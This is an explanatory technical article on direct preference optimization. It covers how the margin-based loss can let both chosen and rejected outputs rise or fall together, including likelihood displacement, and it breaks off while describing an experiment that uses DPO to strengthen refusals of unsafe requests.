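# When preference fine-tuning makes unwanted outputs more likely: risks in use and failures on unfamiliar inputs

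## How preference fine-tuning works and what its loss leaves open

Preference fine-tuning trains a generative model further on judgements that one output is better than another. Developers use it mainly on large language models that have already been trained on a very large body of text, to make them more helpful, better at a task such as mathematics, or more reliable in refusing dangerous requests. Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. A human or automated rater ranked the chosen output above the rejected one.

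In 2023 a group at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without the reinforcement learning that earlier methods needed. In DPO and many related methods, the loss, which is the number that training drives down, depends on how far apart the two outputs have moved in probability, not on how probable either one is now. A training run can therefore look successful while the output that raters rejected becomes more likely than it was before.

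### Probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model builds text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already in place. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up an output gives the probability of the whole output. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

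$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $\pi$ the model (the literature often calls it the policy).

A product of many small numbers is awkward to handle, so researchers take its natural logarithm, called the log-probability, which is a sum over tokens and is always zero or negative. If a model gives each token of a 50-token output a probability of about 0.37, the output has a log-probability of about −50 and a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². Probabilities this small are typical for any particular long passage, because there are so many other ways to write one. Changes in log-probability are easier to interpret. A rise of one unit makes an output about 2.7 times as likely, and a rise of seven units makes it about 1,100 times as likely.

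Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good example outputs. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of each example, so minimizing it makes the examples more likely. The loss has no term for unwanted outputs, and these can become more likely too. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat on correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The log-probabilities of incorrect solutions to the same problems also rose, and stayed close to those of the correct ones. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found with two other models and datasets that SFT on chosen outputs alone raised the probabilities of both chosen and rejected outputs. Such results are a good reason to include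 the rejected output in the loss.

### Where the pairs come from

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call preference pairs on-policy when the model generates both outputs and human or AI raters then label them, and off-policy when both outputs come from a static dataset.

Pang and colleagues used on-policy data in their mathematics experiment. For each of about 7,500 problems, they sampled 30 solutions from the current model and sorted them by whether the final answer matched the known one. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, ten pairs per problem, which came to between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs after filtering. They trained the model on these pairs, sampled solutions from the new model, and repeated the procedure for four rounds in all. Because the model failed every attempt at some problems, they also added the human-written solution to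 the correct set, so the data did not come entirely from the model.

UltraFeedback, a public dataset, is a common source of off-policy data. It contains outputs from models of different ability, so a pair may compare an answer from GPT-4 with one from GPT-3.5. The model being trained may have produced neither answer, and may assign both a low probability before fine-tuning.

The boundary between the two kinds of data is blurred because a model changes as it trains, so pairs it generated at the start gradually stop being typical of it. Tajwar and colleagues use "on-policy" only for methods that keep drawing new outputs during training, so they class ordinary DPO as offline even when its pairs came from the starting model. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) distinguishes standard DPO from online DPO, in which the current model keeps generating new pairs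 and a reward model ranks them.

### From reward models to the DPO loss

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts by training a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is a network that gives a prompt and an output a single score, $r(x, y)$. The method assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a rater prefers the chosen output is $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. The language model then generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the language model towards higher scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the model that SFT produced. The penalty is a constant, $\beta$,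 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The procedure works, but it requires several models and a great deal of sampling during training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model by a change of variables. The penalised objective has a known exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

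$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It would be very expensive to compute, since it is a sum over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms, Δ, leaves the DPO loss in this form:

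$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each item has a prompt $x$, a chosen output $y_w$ (w for winner) and a rejected output $y_l$ (l for loser). The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, does not change. So $\Delta(y)$ is how far an output's log-probability has moved from its reference value. The function $\sigma$ is the same as before, log is the natural logarithm, and $\beta$ is a positive number the developer sets. Pang and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 in their mathematics experiment and settled on 0.1.

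The loss on a pair contains four log-probabilities, which can be regrouped by model. Let the margin $M$ be the log-probability of the chosen output minus that of the rejected output. For a single pair the loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}\,]\big)$$

The loss depends only on the change in the margin between the two log-probabilities. Raising or lowering both by the same amount does not change the loss.

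### Two outcomes with the same loss

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected response −52, with $\beta$ = 0.1. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin has not changed and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. We can now compare two ways training might turn out.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Probability of the rejected output, relative to the start |
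|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | −52 | 2 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| Outcome A | −40 | −45 | 5 | 0.554 | about 1,100 times as high |
| Outcome B | −60 | −65 | 5 | 0.554 | about 440,000 times lower |

In outcome A the chosen output has gained 10 units and the rejected output 7, a difference of 3. In outcome B the chosen output has lost 10 and the rejected output 13, again a difference of 3. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.3 in both cases. σ(0.3) is 0.574, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 0.554. A developer who watches only the loss will see the same improvement in both outcomes.

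The rejected output in A still has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so it is very unlikely to appear word for word. But the SFT experiments above suggest that making one output more likely tends to make similar outputs more likely too. If a rejected answer that gives dangerous instructions has become 1,100 times more likely, it is worth checking whether paraphrases of it have also become more likely.

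In DPO, the reference model does not prevent this, because the loss on a given pair depends on the reference model only through its margin, which is 2 in the example. That margin sets the baseline for the gap between the trained model's two log-probabilities but does not hold either one in place. Reference log-probabilities of −150 and −152 would have produced exactly the same losses for A and B. In reinforcement learning, the reference model limits drift of any kind through the KL penalty, which applies to whatever the trained model generates.

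The strength of the training signal is also the same in A and B. Rafailov and colleagues break the gradient of the loss (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters) into a push that raises the probability of the chosen output and a push that lowers that of the rejected one, with the same weight on both. That weight is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta[M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}])$, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.426 in both A and B. Training therefore doesn't push down harder on a rejected output that has already risen by seven units. Each push alone would have its expected effect, but both act on the same parameters, so the combined step can raise both outputs.

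The 2023 derivation is still correct. If the data contained enough comparisons to link every possible output for a prompt to every other, the loss would determine all their relative probabilities, and therefore their absolute probabilities, since these must sum to one. But a real dataset compares only two outputs, or a handful, out of a vast number. Whether a pair ends up like A or like B depends on how much probability all the remaining outputs hold, and the loss has no term for them. Tajwar and colleagues make the general point that the main preference methods share the same optimum in theory, but reaching it would take full coverage of the data and unlimited computation.

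Razin and colleagues show that several other losses, including IPO and SLiC, depend only on the margin, like DPO's, but differ in the shape of the function. The reward model's loss also depends only on a difference between scores, but this does no harm because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the best language model unchanged. In DPO, the scores are the language model's log-probabilities, so a common shift in them changes what the model is likely to write.

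### Three ways a pair can move

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways the margin can widen. The chosen output's log-probability can rise while the rejected output's falls. Both can fall, with the rejected output's falling further, as in outcome B. Or both can rise, with the chosen output's rising further, as in outcome A. Most people assume DPO does the first, which can give the same loss as the other two. In the example, log-probabilities of −49 and −54 would also give 0.554. Yuan and colleagues call the first case ideal, but add that when both outputs come from a model still in training, it is not clear what should happen to either.

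All three outcomes occur in practice. In experiments on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, Yuan and colleagues recorded one run in which both log-probabilities trended upwards, most clearly towards the end, and another in which both trended downwards. The margin grew in both runs. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made both outputs less likely when they trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on the AlpacaFarm dataset. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen output became more likely and the rejected one less likely. They suspect that UltraFeedback's pairs are easier to separate because the two answers differ more in content. They may be right, but the two set-ups also differ in model size and starting point, so the comparison cannot isolate the reason. They also studied a toy problem under more controlled conditions. With few prompts, the chosen output again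 became more likely and the rejected one less likely. As the number of prompts grew, the chosen output's probability began to fall too, and the lost probability went to outputs outside the data.

Reports of joint movement date from 2024. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, credit Pal and colleagues with observing earlier that year that chosen outputs lose probability under DPO. Tajwar and colleagues and Pang and colleagues described the same decline that April. In October, Yuan and colleagues reported that chosen and rejected outputs can also rise in probability together.

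*From r to Q* also argues that some decline is expected. For outputs sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability after training equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever training has changed the model's probabilities. If the developer built the reference model by SFT on the chosen outputs, those outputs resemble samples from it, so their log-probability should fall too. The paper's experiment with Pythia-2.8B on the TL;DR data is consistent with this. After SFT, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected outputs declined under DPO, while without SFT there was little trend and those of the chosen outputs stayed above their starting level. Tajwar and colleagues reply that the argument requires the reference model to match the distribution of chosen outputs exactly, which typical training does not achieve, and that the log-probabilities of chosen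 outputs often fall anyway. They point instead to several causes, including the amount of data, the model's capacity and the similarity between the chosen and rejected outputs.

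## When the rejected output itself becomes more likely

Most early reports of chosen and rejected outputs moving together in probability concerned chosen outputs that became less likely. A developer who included a dangerous answer as a rejected output has more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which training makes that answer more likely. Yuan and colleagues showed in 2024 that both cases follow from the same arithmetic. A DPO step changes parameters that both outputs share, so each output's log-probability depends on the change meant for the other output as well as its own. They called this effect gradient entanglement.

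### One training step on one pair

The gradient of a log-probability is a list of numbers, one for each parameter in training. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Let $g_w$ be this gradient for the chosen output and $g_l$ the one for the rejected output. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta c\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad c = \sigma(-\beta[M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}])$$

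where $c$ is the weight that both pushes share. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. The parameters therefore change by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\beta c$$

If the step is small, the change in any log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. (To get the inner product of two lists, multiply the matching entries and add up the results.) This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the log-probability as a straight line over the length of the step. Putting $\Delta\theta$ into it gives the two formulas at the centre of the analysis:

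$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

The squared norm $\|g_w\|^2$ is the inner product of the chosen gradient with itself, and it measures how much the push on the chosen output makes that output more likely. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how much a push on one output affects the other. If it is positive, pushing the chosen output up also makes the rejected output more likely, and pushing the rejected output down also makes the chosen output less likely.

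Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the change in the margin, $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. So, to this approximation, a step on a pair widens that pair's margin unless $g_w = g_l$, regardless of whether each output becomes more or less likely.

$C$ is always positive, so it affects the size of the two changes but not their direction. The learning rate, $\beta$ and the reference model enter the formulas only through $C$. So if a step would make the rejected output more likely, adjusting any of these three changes only the size of the increase.

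### The condition for a rise

The chosen output gains probability when the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected output loses probability when the inner product is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues call these two requirements the gradient condition. If both hold, the chosen output becomes more likely and the rejected output less likely, as the developer intends, but if only one holds, both probabilities rise or both fall. The table gives an example of each case, with changes in units of $C$.

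| Squared norm, chosen | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 2 | +7 | −2 | +9 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |

With squared norms of 9 and 4, an inner product of 2 gives the intended result. Raising the inner product to 5 makes both outputs more likely. Swapping the norms while keeping the inner product at 5 makes both less likely. In the last two cases the margin widens by 3 units, so the loss improves equally, as it did in outcomes A and B.

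A step on one pair can make its rejected output more likely only if the chosen gradient $g_w$ has a larger norm than the rejected gradient $g_l$. The rejected output becomes more likely only if $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle > \|g_l\|^2$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle \le \|g_w\|\,\|g_l\|$. Together these give $\|g_w\|\,\|g_l\| > \|g_l\|^2$, so $\|g_w\| > \|g_l\|$.

The rejected output becomes more likely only if the chosen gradient is larger than the rejected one and the two point in similar directions. Similarity of direction is usually measured by cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the product of the norms, which runs from −1 to 1. The rejected output becomes more likely when the cosine similarity exceeds $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. In the example the norms are 3 and 2, so the threshold is 0.67. An inner product of 5 gives a cosine similarity of 0.83, which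 is above the threshold, and an inner product of 2 gives 0.33, which is below it. The closer the norms are, the more closely the gradients must align, and with equal norms the two outputs cannot both become more likely.

In the model's output layer, a token to which the model assigns high probability contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while a low-probability token contributes a lot. A chosen output whose tokens are improbable will therefore tend to have a larger gradient than a rejected output whose tokens are probable. Length can also make the chosen gradient larger, because an output's gradient is a sum over its tokens. Yuan and colleagues note that when one output in a pair is much longer than the other, one gradient can be significantly larger.

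### Why similar texts have aligned gradients

Yuan and colleagues found that two outputs are harder to separate when they share most of their wording, even though the difference between them is clear. They traced this to individual tokens.

They first analyzed outputs of a single token, assuming that only the model's last layer can change and that the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ candidate tokens. The inner product of the two gradients is then $-\|h\|^2/M$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt. Because it is negative, raising the chosen token's log-probability also lowers the rejected token's, and vice versa. Together, the two pushes raise the chosen token's log-probability by $C\|h\|^2$ and lower the rejected token's by the same amount.

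Yuan and colleagues then considered longer outputs that differ in one token in the middle. The tokens before the difference have identical gradients in the two outputs, so they cancel in $g_w - g_l$, and in this simplified model their probabilities do not change. The differing token becomes more likely in the chosen output. The tokens after it are the same in both outputs but follow slightly different contexts, so their gradients are similar but not identical. Like Pal and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues assumed that the shared ending is more likely after the chosen token than after the rejected one. Under this assumption, every token in the ending loses probability in the chosen output, so a longer ending means a larger fall.

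Under the opposite assumption, the rejected output can become more likely. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and the model gives a shared ending token a probability of 0.6 after the chosen word and 0.9 after the rejected word. With the representation scaled to length one, the squared norms for that token are 0.32 and 0.02, and the inner product is 0.08. The token gains 0.24 units in the chosen output and 0.06 in the rejected one. If the two differing words started with equal probability, the rejected word itself loses 1 unit, so 17 such ending tokens would be enough to make the whole rejected output more likely. Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows how words shared with the chosen output can make a rejected output more likely.

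To test the token-level account, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to label the sentiment of short statements. They wrote the labels in three styles:

- a single word, "positive" or "negative"
- a short sentence in which a word follows the label, such as "It has a positive sentiment"
- the same sentence with "based on my judgement" at the end

The chosen label became more likely in the single-word style and less likely in both sentence styles, falling further in the one with the longer ending. The cosine similarity between the chosen and rejected gradients quickly turned negative for single words. It was positive for the sentences, and higher for the longer one. Within the long sentences, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for identical words were much more similar, with a cosine similarity close to 1 for some pairs of tokens.

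These results support the claim that shared wording aligns the gradients, but they support the exact condition less strongly. Yuan and colleagues write that the measurements agree with the condition, but they plot cosine similarity, and the condition also depends on the sizes of the two gradients. They also don't report a rejected label that became more likely.

### The summarisation experiments

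The evidence that rejected outputs become more likely comes mainly from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. Yuan and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, on this dataset. Over about 5,000 steps of DPO, they tracked the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries in an evaluation set.

The run described earlier in which both averages rose used Mistral, and the one in which both fell used Llama. Within each run, the two averages also moved together from step to step. Yuan and colleagues report similar trends across several other models and datasets.

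They also trained Mistral 7B with eight other losses: IPO, SLiC-HF, R-DPO, SimPO, CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SPPO. Most of these change how the loss measures the margin or add a term that directly rewards the chosen output. The chosen summaries became more likely under all four losses with such a term (CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF). Under SPPO, the chosen summaries became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

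Rewarding the chosen output directly can make the rejected output more likely too, because the extra weight on the chosen gradient also multiplies the inner product in the rejected output's formula. If the inner product is 2 and the rejected gradient's squared norm is 4, tripling the weight on the chosen gradient changes the rejected output's value from 2 − 4 = −2 to 3 × 2 − 4 = +2.

Yuan and colleagues describe the Mistral results in two ways that seem to conflict. They first present the DPO run as a case where the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries rose, especially late in training. But when they compare the nine losses, they write that both tended to fall under DPO and R-DPO, for the same model and data. Both descriptions could be true if the log-probabilities fell and then recovered, though they don't offer that explanation. Their clearest evidence of a rise is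 therefore less secure. The averages also don't show how many individual rejected summaries became more likely, or by how much.

Other work more often reports that both outputs become less likely. Under the one-pair formulas, this can happen only when the rejected output's gradient is larger than the chosen output's. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a toy problem in which DPO drove the probabilities of both outputs towards zero. The literature review in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) covers analyses and experiments in which the average DPO gradient often lowers the chosen output's log-probability, so both outputs become less likely.

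The behaviour of the output layer suggests why joint falls might be more common. In a joint fall, the rejected output loses more probability than the chosen one. As its tokens become less likely, its gradient grows, which makes a further joint fall more likely. In a joint rise, the chosen output gains more and its gradient shrinks, which makes a further rise less likely. Joint rises should therefore fade, but in the Mistral run the rise was clearest towards the end, so something else must have been contributing.

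### Bounds on the change in probability

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, reach the same conditions for probabilities instead of log-probabilities. A small change in a probability is the probability times the change in its logarithm, so each of the two formulas gains a factor of $\pi(y \mid x)$. This factor is positive, so the directions stay the same, but for the same change in log-probability, the probability of an initially more likely output changes more.

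They then use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound each change:

$$\Delta \pi(y_w \mid x) \ge C\,\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\|g_w\|\,(\|g_w\| - \|g_l\|)$$

$$\Delta \pi(y_l \mid x) \le C\,\pi(y_l \mid x)\,\|g_l\|\,(\|g_w\| - \|g_l\|)$$

If the rejected gradient is larger, the upper bound on the change in the rejected output's log-probability is negative, so that output must become less likely. If the chosen gradient is larger, the chosen output must become more likely, but the rejected output may become more or less likely. For example, if the squared norm is 9 for the chosen gradient and 4 for the rejected one, the chosen output's log-probability rises by at least $3C$ and the rejected output's rises by at most $2C$. These bounds use only the sizes of the two gradients, so they are easier to apply than the full condition but less precise.

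Jian and colleagues compared the formulas with a DPO run on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The chosen output's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected output's fell throughout. The signs of the bracketed gradient terms matched these changes. The chosen term began positive and turned negative, and the rejected term stayed negative. This run checks the formulas more closely than the GPT-2 test, but the rejected output never became more likely during it.

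Jian and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that the chosen output's probability always gains at least as much as the rejected output's. Their proof uses an inequality that is reversed when the inner product is positive, which is when entanglement occurs. With squared norms of 9 and 4 and an inner product of 5, the chosen output's probability rises by 4$C$ times its starting value, and the rejected output's rises by $C$ times its own. The rejected output therefore gains more probability in absolute terms if it began more than four times as likely as the chosen one, and a difference of 1.4 in log-probability is enough for that. For a small step on one pair, DPO does guarantee that the gap between the log-probabilities widens.

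The other problem is in the training objective they propose. To prevent rejected outputs from becoming more likely, they recommend keeping the chosen gradient no larger than the rejected one, which follows from their bound. But the penalty they add to the loss, $\max(0, \|g_l\| - \|g_w\|)$, applies when the rejected gradient is larger. It therefore favours protecting the chosen output, while allowing the rejected one to become more likely.

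### Several pairs and many steps

Both derivations describe one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Jian and colleagues ignore the second-order terms because, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a gradient norm of about 1, they estimate those terms at around 10⁻¹⁰, against 10⁻⁵ for the first-order terms. That is reasonable for a single step, but a training run has thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. Many developers also use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the update does not point exactly along $g_w - g_l$ and is not guaranteed even to widen the margin.

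Batches matter more. In a batch of $B$ pairs, the step averages the pushes from all of them, and the change in the rejected output of pair $i$ becomes

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i) \approx \frac{\eta\beta}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} c_j\,\langle g_{l,i},\; g_{w,j} - g_{l,j}\rangle$$

The term with $j = i$ is the effect already derived. Every other term is spillover from a different pair, usually with a different prompt. Suppose a pair's own term is −2, as in the first row of the table, and another pair in the batch has a chosen output that resembles this rejected one. If that other pair contributes +5, the total is +3 and the rejected output becomes more likely. With a different mix of pairs, the spillover could instead cancel an increase from the pair's own term.

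The Cauchy–Schwarz restriction doesn't apply to these other terms. A batch can therefore raise the probability of a rejected output whose gradient is larger than the chosen output's, which a step on that pair alone cannot do. For example, in a dataset that mixes ordinary requests for help with unsafe ones, a pair that rewards detailed instructions could raise the probability of a detailed dangerous answer elsewhere in the batch. A developer who checks the gradient condition pair by pair would miss this.

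The influence also accumulates between batches. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a one-step analysis of each response is often enough for SFT, but DPO requires following the influence of different samples within and across passes through the data. For the TL;DR runs, which lasted thousands of steps, the one-pair formulas can explain why the two curves tend to move together, but a single pair is not enough to predict which way they will go.

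## Where the probability goes when both outputs become less likely

For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so when training makes both outputs in a pair less likely, some other outputs must become more likely.

The two outputs in the pair free almost no probability when they become less likely. In outcome B, the chosen output began with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so even losing all of it would not change what the model writes. Behaviour changes visibly only when a whole family of similar outputs, such as every way of declining a request, loses probability together.

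Razin and colleagues named the phenomenon likelihood displacement. By their definition it has occurred if training lowered the loss and also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen outputs:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Displacement is benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the chosen output (for instance, paraphrases of it), and catastrophic if they are substantially worse (for instance, outputs that mean the opposite).

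The same fall in probability can be benign in one task and catastrophic in another. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so when a correct solution loses probability, almost any output that gains it is wrong. Razin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. A request for general advice has many acceptable answers, so displacement is probably often benign for such requests. Developers' success in using DPO to improve instruction following supports this.

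### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues traced where the probability went in a simple case, with one prompt and outputs of one token each. A single token can hold nearly all the probability at its position, so gains and losses are easy to follow. They took prompts about whether the ends justify the means from Persona, a dataset of questions about whether a model would say a given statement. They gave three small open models one pass of SFT on one-word answers to 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt chosen at random. They repeated this ten times for each setting and discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step.

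| Model | Chosen / rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token | Words of different meaning that gained | Largest gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none | "Yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, yes | "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah | "No" |
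| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none | "yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | "Sure" |

In the most striking case, training OLMo-1B to prefer the token "No" over "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while forms of "Yes" became more likely. By the fifth step, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most in all eight runs that passed the filter.

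The detailed results weaken this finding. The table reports the largest fall between any two steps of a run, and that fall need not begin at the start of training. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", for example, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps, so the 0.96 was a peak reached during training. After 100 steps, the probability was still 0.18 above its starting value. The chosen token also finished far above its starting probability in both Gemma settings and in Llama's "Sure" runs. The formal definition compares the beginning of training with the end, so none of these settings counts as displacement.

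The gains for words of opposite meaning were also brief. By step 25 in OLMo-1B, "Yes" had been replaced as the leading gainer by "no" and "No" with a leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens from plain "No". By step 100, the chosen word or a variant of it had the biggest gain in every setting. In the other models, opposite words were rarely leading gainers, even early on. "Yeah" was one in one of ten Gemma runs, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" each appeared in one of five Llama runs.

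A brief phase can still matter, because an ordinary training run uses each pair only once or a few times and may stop before any recovery. The phase can also last longer under another loss, such as IPO. In all ten IPO runs that trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen 0.50 by step 25, and "no" replaced it only later.

The experiment shows more conclusively which factors are not needed for the chosen output to become less likely. Tajwar and colleagues had pointed to the number of prompts and limited model capacity, and *From r to Q* had pointed to the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues saw the chosen output's probability fall in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt, and also in models that had skipped SFT. Shared wording between the chosen and rejected outputs cannot be necessary either, since each output was only one token long.

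### Why a word of opposite meaning can gain

In its last step, a language model uses $h$, its internal representation of the text so far, to compute a score for every token. Each token $z$ has an unembedding vector $W_z$, and its score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

To raise the chosen token's score, a DPO step moves $h$ towards that token's vector, $W_w$. To lower the rejected token's score, it moves $h$ away from $W_l$. The net movement is along $W_w - W_l$, and it changes the scores of all the other tokens as well. For any token $z$ outside the pair, Razin and colleagues derive

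$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z \mid x) = a\,\big[\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle + c\,\big]$$

where $a$ is positive and $c$ is the same for every such token. The tokens that gain most in log-probability are therefore those whose vectors have the largest inner product with the difference $W_w - W_l$. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction, and the difference can point somewhere quite unlike the chosen token.

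For example, suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "Yes", "No" and "Never", and the first number in each word's vector measures agreement. This number is positive for "Yes", equally large but negative for "Never", and less negative for "No". If $h$ is (0, 1), each word has a score of 1 and so a probability of one third. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (2, 0), which points towards agreement.

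| Word | Unembedding vector | Inner product with (2, 0) | Change in log-probability, in units of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.33 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | −6 | −6.33 |
| Yes | (3, 1) | +6 | +6.67 |

The last column also includes the effect of adjusting the vectors themselves, which favours the chosen word. Even so, "No" loses a little probability, "Never" loses far more, and all of it goes to "Yes". The margin has widened by 6 units, so the training loss falls.

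In real models the vectors have thousands of entries, and their directions have no such labels. Razin and colleagues split $W_w - W_l$ into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for every model and pair they tested. Since unembedding vectors are known to encode meaning, a large perpendicular part means that unrelated or opposite words can gain probability, though we can't predict from its size alone that "Yes" will be the word that gains.

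Razin and colleagues prove that training on a pair can never make its chosen token less likely if $h$ stays fixed and only the vectors change. This agrees with the one-token calculation by Yuan and colleagues, who made the same assumption. Razin and colleagues' theory treats each internal representation as a free parameter, whereas a real network computes them all from shared weights. It also describes the change at only one instant, so it does not explain why "no" later replaced "Yes" in OLMo-1B.

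In longer outputs, displacement also depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two outputs are, which Razin and colleagues measure with their CHES score. It is harder to say which outputs gain. Training generally adds an upward push to the probability of outputs that open with the same words as the chosen one, and a downward push to those that open like the rejected one. Beyond that, Razin and colleagues leave the question open.

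Spillover from other pairs also affects where the probability goes. For one-token outputs, Razin and colleagues show that training on one prompt shifts probability towards its chosen token on other prompts, provided the model represents the prompts similarly. In the Persona data, the model always did so. A chosen output can lose probability this way even when no other pair contradicts it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar effect in longer text, where responses close in meaning to a chosen output became more likely although they were not in the pair. The paper suggests spillover between pairs as a possible cause of displacement.

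### Training a model to refuse

The single-token experiments have little practical consequence, so Razin and colleagues also tested a task in which making the wrong outputs more likely is dangerous. They used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of these requests, as would be usual when a developer is improving an existing product.

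The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues removed 15 of its 450 basic prompts because they lacked suitable human-labelled answers, then used 85% of the rest for training and 15% for testing. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model they were about to train, and an automated judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If exactly one was a refusal, it became the chosen output. Otherwise, they used a separate reward model to pick the better answer.

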